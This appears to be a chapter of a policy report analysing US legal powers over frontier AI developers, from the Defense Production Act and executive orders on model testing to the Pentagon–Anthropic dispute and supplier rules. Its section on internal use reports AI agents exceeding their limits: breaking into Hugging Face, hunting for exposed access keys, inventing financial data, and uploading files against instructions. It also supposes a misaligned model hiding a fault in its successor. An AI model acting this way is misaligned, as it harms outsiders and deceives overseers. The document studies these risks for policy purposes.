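Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to let the government make private industry produce what the country needed in a war. The act now defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a model that can break into a power company's computers has some connection to its purpose. Three of the act's powers could matter to AI developers.

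Section 705 lets the president require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony when necessary to administer the act. The power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. In a typical study, announced in November 2026, the Commerce and War Departments will ask about 500 manufacturers what is holding back 3D printing in defence production, according to Newsroom America. Anyone who willfully refuses a section 705 demand faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large AI developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

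Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers and make the company accept them. In April 2020, HHS used it to order 30,000 ventilators from General Motors. The Pentagon could try to order early access to a model in the same way, but Commerce's rules normally let a supplier reject an order for something it does not sell or has made only for its own use, which may include an unreleased model. Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, but to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. The chips that run a model may be scarce, but the model itself may not be, because a developer can copy it at almost no cost.

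Section 708 protects competitors from antitrust law when they cooperate under a government-sponsored agreement, though the government can't make a company join. The president must first find a direct threat to national defence or preparedness, and the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition could achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in August 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. AI developers could use one to share warnings about dangerous capabilities, or to agree not to release a certain kind of model before outside testing.

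### Biden's reporting requirement

President Biden used section 705 in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which told Commerce to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, certain powerful models. Until Commerce set its own definition, this meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of relevant red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. The dangers tested included biological weapons, software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself, a risk closely related to loss of control.

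This was the closest the federal government has come to supervising training. A company had to report a planned training run before anyone outside the company could use the model. But the order gave Commerce no power to stop the run or the release, however bad the test results were.

In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148.

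In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), Ball and Frazier argue that the act is a poor basis for such requirements. They describe Title VII, which contains section 705, as a "potpourri" of provisions that mostly help the government administer the rest of the act. On their reading, Congress wanted officials to find weak points in the supply chains needed for war, and a general-purpose model may have little to do with any particular defence effort. Cato's Colin Grabow objects to the act more broadly. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), he complains that presidents of both parties have kept widening the idea of national defence, turning the act into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

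The objection is stronger against compulsory testing than against reports. Asking how a developer guards its weights, or whether its model finds flaws in military software, is close to an ordinary study of industrial capacity. Permanent quarterly reports on every large training run look more like regulation, and an order to hand over a working model even more so. Section 705 mentions inspecting property, which might include a model, but the inspection must serve the purposes of the act. No court appears to have decided where the limit lies, because no developer is known to have sued before Trump revoked the order.

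### An act on short extensions

Another president could issue a similar order, but only while section 705 is in force. Congress has nearly let the act expire several times since 2025, and once let it lapse.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The act's main powers expired |
| November 2025 | Congress revived them until January 30, 2026 |
| December 2025 | The annual defence policy law extended them to September 30, 2026 |
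| September 2, 2026 | A stopgap spending bill became law; the Senate text moved the date to December 11 |

Taxpayers for Common Sense counts the Defense Production Act's 2025 lapse as at least the second in 40 years. The later dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) and its 2026 update, and from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The committee's text changed only the act's expiry date. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48.

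Congress therefore has until December 11 to act again. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Senate leaders were preparing on December 3 to combine another stopgap bill with the annual defence bill. Either could extend the act, since Congress has used both kinds of bill to do so in the past year. A separate bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. It would also raise the cap on unspent money in the act's fund from $750 million to $2 billion and set limits on buying company shares under the act.

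If the Defense Production Act lapsed, section 705 and the main powers in Title I would expire, but section 708 would remain in force because it has no expiry date. The government could still help developers make a safety agreement among themselves, but it could not use the act to demand their test results.

### The testing framework in Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration chose a voluntary process instead. Trump had planned to sign an order on May 21, with technology executives present, but cancelled the event. He told reporters, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead, according to Fortune (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the order he signed on June 2 as nearly identical to the May draft. But it made one change important to developers, cutting the government's review period from 90 days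 to 30, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

Under the text the White House published, agencies had 60 days to build a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director applies the label after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If the model would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. A partner might be a bank or power company that needs time to fix its software before criminals can use the same model.

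The delay before a public release could therefore be longer than thirty days. The order doesn't specify how long the trusted partners should have the model to themselves, or what happens if the tests go badly. It does state that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model.

The label depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could design a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws might never receive it. The timetable also counts back from a planned launch date, which a model kept for a company's own staff would not have.

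Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order puts an intelligence agency, the NSA, in charge of evaluating commercial models. That makes sense for testing hacking ability, since the NSA knows which attacks work against well-defended systems. But the tests are classified and the order sets no standard for the label, so developers have limited ability to challenge it, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

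### CAISI's role

The government was already testing frontier models through CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have submitted models to it, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

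CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public disclosure of the testing. CAISI has no power to subpoena a model, fine a company that withholds one, or delay a release. If it finds that a developer's safeguards are weak, it can tell the developer and other agencies, which may have powers of their own.

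The June order has the NSA's director decide which models to label and gives NIST's director a consulting role through the commerce secretary. It does not name CAISI. A month earlier, Ball and Frazier had recommended giving CAISI the leading role. They wanted developers to let the center examine models with significant new abilities two or three weeks before release. CAISI would use public, objective tests and warn CISA if a model put important systems at risk. If a serious incident seemed imminent, officials could draw on an existing federal fund to help hospitals, utilities and local governments find and repair weaknesses.

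This would put early access to use, because a test alone doesn't fix anything. Ball and Frazier expect developers to agree because no company wants to be blamed for a wave of attacks after skipping a federal test. They imagine a lab releasing a powerful hacking model days before an election and then facing claims that someone had used it against voting systems. The risk of blame gives a famous company a good reason to cooperate, but it has less influence on a company the public has never heard of or one that expects to fail.

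### GPT-5.6 and the charge of hidden licensing

The administration intervened in releases before its framework was due. On June 26, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but offered it only to a small group of trusted partners. The company said it had shown the government the model's capabilities and was limiting the preview at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned open access. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

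In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that this amounts to licensing without a law. Conner says the government now sets the standard for a new model, decides who may use it early, and controls when the public gets it. Together these steps create a licensing system, Conner writes, though no single one does. OpenAI received its request two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, so it knew what might happen to a company that refused.

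The evidence for pressure is strong. By the administration's own account, it used export controls against Anthropic only after the company would not fix or withdraw Fable 5. OpenAI could see the risk of similar treatment without receiving a threat. Altman's comment also makes it unlikely that OpenAI would have chosen a limited preview without pressure.

The evidence for a licensing system is weaker. A licence permits something that would otherwise be illegal, and no known law barred OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 to Americans on June 26. OpenAI said it had told the government about its partners' participation, which does not necessarily mean that officials chose them. Axios described a "green light", which may mean only that officials had withdrawn their request. One delayed launch also can't show that every developer now waits for approval.

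The framework might settle the question, but the administration has kept it secret. The administration reportedly finished the document in early August but had not published it by October 13. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) complained that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests models before release.

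Conner mainly worries that officials could abuse the process. They could name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. A president could delay one company's model while a rival in which the president's family had invested went ahead, or secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics. Conner offers no evidence that any of this has happened. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk. A secret process also makes it hard for any company to show that officials treated it unfairly.

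### The case for the administration

Conner accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model. Mythos did pose a real danger. According to Ball and Frazier, Britain's AI Security Institute found that it could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. A criminal with such a model could attack many small businesses at once, and most of them have no security staff.

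A voluntary process can respond much faster than an ordinary regulation. The president signed the order about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and agencies had a framework about two months after that. Commerce's 2024 reporting rule was still a draft when Biden left office. Officials can also change a test as soon as models improve, whereas a threshold in a regulation may be out of date before it takes effect. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach" that balanced innovation and security, IAPP reports. OpenAI's twelve-day delay was worthwhile if it gave even a few utilities time to repair serious flaws.

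There is a good reason to classify the tests too. Published test questions could show attackers which weaknesses the government worries about, and a developer could train its model to score below the threshold without making it safer. These risks come from publishing the questions, not the procedure, so the government could still publish who decides, how long a review may last and how a company can object.

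The voluntary approach may also miss the developers that most need testing. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major companies decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find a problem. It adds that companies that cooperate may face closer questioning about their training data and model design.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October, the president gave a new group the job of deciding what the federal government should be responsible for. Trump announced it on October 4, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the FTC chairman lead it. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks among the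 other members. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due about February 1, 2027.

The group will consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure companies and AI developers, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The announcement gave the group no new legal power, and a president cannot create such power by forming a committee. The group could still make existing powers more effective by bringing together the agencies that hold them. For example, the FTC can order a company to supply information for a study, and the intelligence agencies can help the FTC ask better questions. If the group recommends compulsory testing, it will have to find a statute that allows such testing or ask the new Congress to pass one.

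### When a company refuses

Suppose a developer tells the government that it will release a powerful hacking model next week without submitting it for testing. The government could respond in several ways, but none was designed for this purpose.

| Response | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again through CAISI | Access, if the company changes its mind | No penalty for refusing |
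| Demand information under section 705 | Reports of tests the company has run | Cannot delay the release; may lapse on December 11 |
| Order access under Title I | A model for defence agencies to examine | The company may not have to supply an unreleased product |
| Send an export-control letter | A cutoff of foreign users | Answering a prompt may not be an export |
| Stop buying from the company | Loss of federal contracts | Little effect on a company that has none |

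The company could challenge each formal response in court, where a judge could ask which statute authorized the demand and whether the government had followed it. Federal courts usually can't review an informal request, because they generally hear challenges only to final agency decisions with legal consequences. The administration can therefore get a delay by asking for it, without having to defend its legal position.

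A company might still be able to sue over a request backed by a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors notices about books it considered unsuitable for young people. The notices were officially just advice, but the police followed them up, and the Supreme Court treated the system as unconstitutional censorship. The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) to a New York official accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. An AI developer would have to show that officials had threatened it and that releasing its model was protected speech, which is an unsettled question. It would also have to be willing to sue a government that might be its customer, and most companies would rather launch the product after a twelve-day delay than go to court.

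Published standards would help even if no one sued. A developer could test its own model against them before setting a launch date, and a rival could see whether officials had made an exception. Currently, two companies with equally dangerous models might wait different lengths of time without either knowing why.

The government's influence also depends on what a company has to lose. OpenAI wanted a worldwide launch and good relations with Washington, so a request was enough. A small developer with no federal contracts and few foreign customers could ignore the same request. If it planned to publish its model's weights, officials would have to find a legal power to stop it before the upload.

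## Can rules on AI's users reach its developers?

An agency with no power over an AI developer can still put pressure on it by setting rules for the banks, hospitals or airlines that buy its model, because those buyers can write matching demands into their contracts. This works fairly well for data security and reliable service, which buyers want anyway, but badly for dangers that fall on people other than the buyer.

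### How a bank passes on a demand

Suppose a bank pays for a developer's online model to read loan files and answer customers' questions. Federal examiners inspect the bank regularly and hold it responsible for work it outsources. In June 2023, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) published joint guidance advising banks to investigate a supplier before signing, to negotiate for audit rights and prompt notice of security breaches, and to plan for the supplier's failure.

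The bank therefore asks the developer for these terms, and the developer may ask its cloud company for the same ones. If the developer refuses, examiners can criticize the bank for relying on that developer. In a serious case, the agencies can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, which may mean the bank has to drop the model. The developer then loses a customer but has broken no banking rule. Recalls of products that contain a model pressure developers in much the same way.

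In guidance dating from 2011, the banking agencies also expected banks to have independent experts challenge any model that produced important estimates, such as the chance that a borrower would default. A bank that bought a model was supposed to get evidence from the seller about the model's design, limits and test results. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks' suppliers also relied heavily on this guidance.

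The agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new version still covers products from outside suppliers but excludes generative AI and agents, which the agencies called "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies also promised not to criticize a bank for failing to follow the new version, and expected it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that community banks did not have to revalidate their models every year.

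The exclusion is defensible because a bank can check a default forecast against the loans that later went bad, but has no such record for a model that summarizes contracts. Still, it is odd that the guidance covers an ordinary credit score but not the frontier model that reads the loan file. A bank must still operate safely whichever model it uses, but it can no longer point a reluctant developer to a federal document that calls for the model's test results. American Banker reported that the agencies had left bankers to work out many concerns about AI agents on their own. The agencies said they would ask the public about banks' use of generative AI, but they had not yet done so as of July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

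### The Bank Service Company Act

Bank regulators can also inspect some suppliers directly. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, if a bank has an outsider perform certain services, its regulator may examine that work as though the bank were doing it on its own premises. These services include bookkeeping, accounting, preparing statements and notices, and "similar functions". The bank must tell the regulator about the arrangement within 30 days. The agencies examine the largest suppliers jointly, so each bank doesn't have to negotiate its own inspection. Federal Reserve examiners reportedly visited an Amazon site in Virginia in 2019 to review its cloud business.

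The act would probably cover some of a frontier developer's work. If its model sorts a bank's transactions or drafts its customer notices on the developer's servers, the developer is doing clerical work for the bank. The developer could argue that it sells a general tool, like a spreadsheet, and that the bank's own staff do the work with it. That argument is weaker for an AI agent that completes the task alone. It is much stronger if the bank downloads published weights and runs them itself, because the developer then performs no service. Many banks buy models through a cloud company. The act covers services that a bank obtains "by contract or otherwise", which might include those of a developer behind the cloud company, but the developer could dispute this.

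Even if a developer counted as a bank's service provider, examiners could review only part of its business. They could ask how it protects the bank's data, whether the service might fail and how it tests updates. They could probably also ask how it guards the weights of the model the bank uses, since a thief could use them to look for ways to attack the bank. But the act covers the performance of the service, and testing whether a model can design a pathogen has little to do with a service such as drafting notices. Examiners would have even less basis for inspecting the training of a model that no bank has bought.

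Under a 2021 rule, suppliers covered by the act must also promptly tell affected banks about any computer-security incident that seriously disrupts a service for four hours or more. A developer might therefore have to tell its bank customers about an outage, but not about a theft of its model weights that didn't disrupt service.

The financial regulators' broadest power does little to reach AI developers. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior regulators, can place some nonbank companies under Federal Reserve supervision, but only if at least 85% of their revenue or assets is tied to financial activities. No leading AI developer is close to that threshold, even if hundreds of banks depend on its model.

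### A hospital's suppliers

Health privacy law covers suppliers more clearly. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to hospitals and their "business associates". These are outside companies that handle identifiable patient information for a hospital, which must have a contract with each one. Congress strengthened the law in 2009, and HHS can now fine the supplier as well.

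If a hospital sends patients' notes to a developer's online model, the developer normally becomes a "business associate" under HIPAA. It must assess its security risks, control who can see the notes, report breaches to the hospital and bind its own subcontractors to similar terms. It may use the notes only as the contract and HIPAA's privacy rules allow, which normally prevents it from training a general-purpose model on them without the patients' permission. HIPAA therefore reaches an earlier stage of development than banking law does, the choice of training data.

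But the developer owes these duties because it holds patient information. If the hospital first removes everything that could identify a patient, or runs the model on its own machines, the developer receives no such information and owes nothing under HIPAA. Theft of a model's weights would not be a HIPAA breach if the model had never been trained on patients' notes. HHS also could not use the law to ask what else the model can do.

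### The government as a customer

The federal government can set conditions on the AI models it buys even if it has no regulatory power over the seller. In July 2025, for example, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

Conditions on how contractors run the rest of their business need more legal support. Presidents usually rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, which lets them set policies they consider necessary for economy and efficiency in federal purchasing. Courts have asked whether a condition has a "reasonably close nexus" to those goals. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit upheld President Carter's requirement that contractors follow wage and price guidelines, because lower prices would plausibly save the government money. Later presidents used the law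 to require contractors to check employees' immigration status and provide paid sick leave, according to the Center for American Progress's *The White House*.

The test has become harder to pass. Challengers won injunctions against two of President Biden's conditions for contractors, a rule on Covid-19 vaccination and a $15 minimum wage. In the vaccine cases, several appeals courts thought the president was using contracts to make public-health policy. The Center for American Progress argues that the reasoning in these cases would not apply to its proposal to protect contractors' employees from badly designed AI management software.

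For frontier models, the answer would depend on the contract condition. Requiring a developer to secure the model it sells to the government is obviously connected to the purchase. So is requiring it to protect the weights of its public model, if the two models share most of their design. But if the president barred every contractor from releasing a model that could design a pathogen, the government would save little on its purchases, and a court would probably see the same problem as in the vaccine cases.

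The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could also attach tracking or licensing conditions to contracts under Title III of the Defense Production Act, under which the government pays companies to expand industrial capacity. A developer could avoid the conditions by not taking the money.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The biggest test of the government's power as a customer came in 2026, when the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic remove limits on how the military could use Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

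In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

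Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March, the Pentagon made formal designations under two different laws.

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's control over Claude. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could change the model's guardrails and weights, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. This led him to worry that the company might disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, said a supplier should not embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private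 veto over lawful operations" (AFPI).

Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that current law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. It also showed that it could not see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, so it had no technical means to enforce its limits. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Before the designation, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told officials that Anthropic did not object to the operation Michael mentioned.

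Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, and the courts disagreed.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may, among other things, "manipulate" a product |
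| Court | Federal trial court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by 2–1 (September 25) |
| Position in November | Set aside | In force while Anthropic sought a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the formal designation, Michael was still telling Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin also held that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. But as Popular AI (2026) emphasizes in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, her order leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

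The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the second designation, weighing one company's financial losses against the military's need to choose its AI suppliers during a war (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September it upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the military considered necessary (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic could not access a model once it was installed, but it trained every new version, and the Pentagon would eventually need one. The majority thought a company's motives did not matter under the 2018 law. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but unlike Lin, it found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's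 views.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate", listed alongside sabotage, meant deliberate and deceptive interference, not openly enforcing a contract. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

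If the September ruling stands, almost any developer could qualify as a supply-chain risk, since they all shape their models' behavior through training. This administration used the 2018 law against a developer whose limits were too strict, and a later one could just as easily use it against a developer whose safeguards were too weak. But the government could only remove the model from its own systems and related contract work, so the developer could keep selling it to everyone else.

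### What buyers don't ask for

Most buyers have far less bargaining power than the Pentagon. A bank with three branches can usually only accept or reject the developer's standard contract. The agencies acknowledged this in their 2023 guidance and suggested that banks might negotiate together or look for another supplier. But switching suppliers helps little if every leading developer offers similar terms.

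Buyers also know little about the model. The bank can try it on old loan files, but normally it cannot see the developer's unpublished tests or examine the weights. Developers have a good reason to withhold the weights, because each additional copy could be stolen. The Pentagon got more access than most customers, since it and its cloud suppliers tested each new version of Claude before using it. But those tests imitated the work Claude would do for the military, and a model could pass them and still give dangerous help to a stranger.

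More fundamentally, the buyer has no reason of its own to ask about such help. Suppose, as in the FTC example, that a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic each year. The bank would suffer in a pandemic, but canceling its contract would not make one less likely, because millions of other people would still be using the model. Its lawyers will negotiate about data leaks and bad loans instead, because the bank can reduce its exposure to those by choosing a different supplier.

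Pressure from customers can loosen a model's restrictions as well as tighten them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to allow them, which made sense for disease experts.

Developers can also avoid a buyer's demands. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business rather than accept the new terms, and a developer that disliked banking rules could stop selling to banks. A developer could also make a special version for one sector, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov for national security customers, and leave the public version unchanged. A developer that publishes its weights may have no contract with its users, and a model that only a company's own staff use has no buyer.

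### Can large buyers set a standard for everyone?

A developer may still find it cheaper to meet the strictest customer's demands everywhere than to maintain two sets of practices. Federal contractors employ one in five American workers, according to the Center for American Progress, and few developers would want to lose the government, banks and hospitals as customers. If all three asked for the same protections, those could become standard terms for other customers too. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives this argument some support. Hegseth told Anthropic that the military had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

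The argument that rules on AI's users can reach its developers is strongest for safeguards that a developer cannot easily provide to one customer alone. If a bank insists on background checks for everyone with access to a model's weights, or on limits to how much data can leave the developer's building, those measures protect every other user of the same model. Bank and health regulators could therefore help by agreeing on security terms and asking for them together, especially if examiners could verify compliance under the Bank Service Company Act.

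Refusals and monitoring are much easier to vary by customer. A developer can run the same weights with strict filters for a hospital and looser ones for the public, at little extra cost. The hospital's contract could specify which questions its version must refuse, and the public version could still answer them.

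## Does any agency oversee training and internal use?

A developer doesn't need any agency's approval to train a model, and no federal law generally requires it to report what an unreleased model can do or how its staff are using it. While only staff use the model, there is no buyer who could ask for better terms, and usually no patient, passenger or misled customer for an agency to protect. Federal officials can still regulate the company's generators, its foreign engineers, its working conditions and what it tells investors.

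### One model before its release

Suppose a developer builds a data center, trains a model there for three months, and then uses it internally for six months before any customer has access to it.

Data center construction is the most regulated part. Large gas turbines usually need a Clean Air Act permit, mostly issued by state and local agencies under the EPA's supervision, and filling in wetlands requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. In July 2025, the county health department in Memphis gave xAI an air permit for 15 gas turbines at its data center there. Officials can delay construction for months over these permits. But an air permit limits pollution and doesn't restrict the models trained at the site, so the developer needs no new permit to start a second, more dangerous training run on the same machines.

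A developer doesn't have to notify the federal government when it begins training a model, because President Biden's reporting requirement ended with the order that created it. Export law may apply if a foreign engineer can open or copy the weights, but normally only if Commerce has sent the company a letter. The developer's staff can ask CAISI for help testing the model, but they don't have to.

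| Step | Federal duty that may apply | What the duty leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Building the data center | Air and wetland permits | What the computers will train |
| Giving researchers the weights | Export licence for foreign employees, if Commerce demands one | Everything American employees do |
| Training | None specific to the model | The size, purpose and results of the run |
| Testing | Secrecy rules, if the model produces nuclear weapons information | Other dangerous abilities |
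| Internal use | Workplace safety and honesty toward investors | Most dangers to the public |

### Why these months matter

Model weights are worth stealing long before release, because an unfinished model may be stronger than anything on sale and not yet trained to refuse dangerous requests. The Economic Espionage Act punishes the thief but does not set security standards for the developer. Under trade secret law, an owner must take reasonable measures to keep a secret, but the only consequence of failing to do so is losing the right to sue over it.

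Internal use also shapes later models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as upstream of release, because a company that uses its best system to speed up research is deciding what the public will get next, and when. Companies are already doing this on a large scale. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. A misaligned model that monitored training runs would have a good chance to hide a fault in its successor.

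Some failures appear only when people start using a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. Their use revealed new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused access and wrote new tests. A law that applied only at release would not have covered the months of internal use.

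An unreleased model can also affect outsiders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, a model searched public code for other people's exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and invented earnings data when it could not find the real figures. In another, agents uploaded a workbook to public websites despite instructions to use only local files. The earliest incident happened in October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it.

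Many security experts told Axios that basic precautions would have prevented many of these incidents. If so, the government could do a lot with ordinary security standards, without waiting for a solution to misalignment. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both weak controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected.

### Workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covers most private employers, whether or not they have released a product. Its general duty clause requires employers to keep the workplace free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm to employees. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect the workplace, fine the employer and order it to remove the hazard. If the danger is imminent, OSHA can ask a judge to stop the work.

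OSHA has applied the general duty clause to unusual hazards. It cited SeaWorld after a killer whale killed a trainer in 2010, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the citation in *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014). The court treated SeaWorld's training and safety rules, which the company said made the work safe enough, as evidence that the company knew the whales were dangerous. OSHA could likewise use an AI developer's incident reports to show that the developer knew its agents got around controls.

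But OSHA would also have to show that the agents endangered employees. Unlike a whale, which can reach a trainer at the edge of the pool, an agent on a server can hurt staff only through something physical, such as a robot or an automated laboratory. OSHA could demand barriers around the robot or better ventilation in the laboratory. Its case would be much weaker for a model that might help a stranger start a pandemic, even though the developer's employees could catch the disease too. The fines are also tiny for a frontier developer, with a maximum of $16,550 for a serious violation in 2025.

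The act forbids employers to punish workers who complain about unsafe conditions. It would protect a researcher who warned that a robot arm had nearly hit someone, but probably not one who warned that the model could design a pathogen, unless the work exposed employees to the pathogen.

### What investors would learn

Companies usually need investors before they have customers, so securities law can make them disclose information early. Listed companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta must describe their main risks in annual reports. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule also requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The theft of a frontier model from Google could easily meet that test.

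These reporting duties did not cover OpenAI in September 2026 because it was a private company, and Anthropic was only preparing to sell shares to the public. A private company may not lie to people who buy its shares, but it can often stay silent. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the SEC's main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements.

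The test for what is material fits catastrophic risk better than the FTC's "likely" does. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude. A small chance of a huge loss can therefore be material. The difficulty is that the loss is the investors' own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listed developer is worth $500 billion and that its model creates the same 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a pandemic as in the FTC example. If the pandemic made the shares worthless, the shareholders' expected loss would be:

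1/10,000 × $500 billion = $50 million a year

That is 0.01% of the company's value, and few investors would notice it. The FTC example came to 100 expected deaths a year. At $13 million each, the public's expected loss would be:

100 × $13 million = $1.3 billion a year

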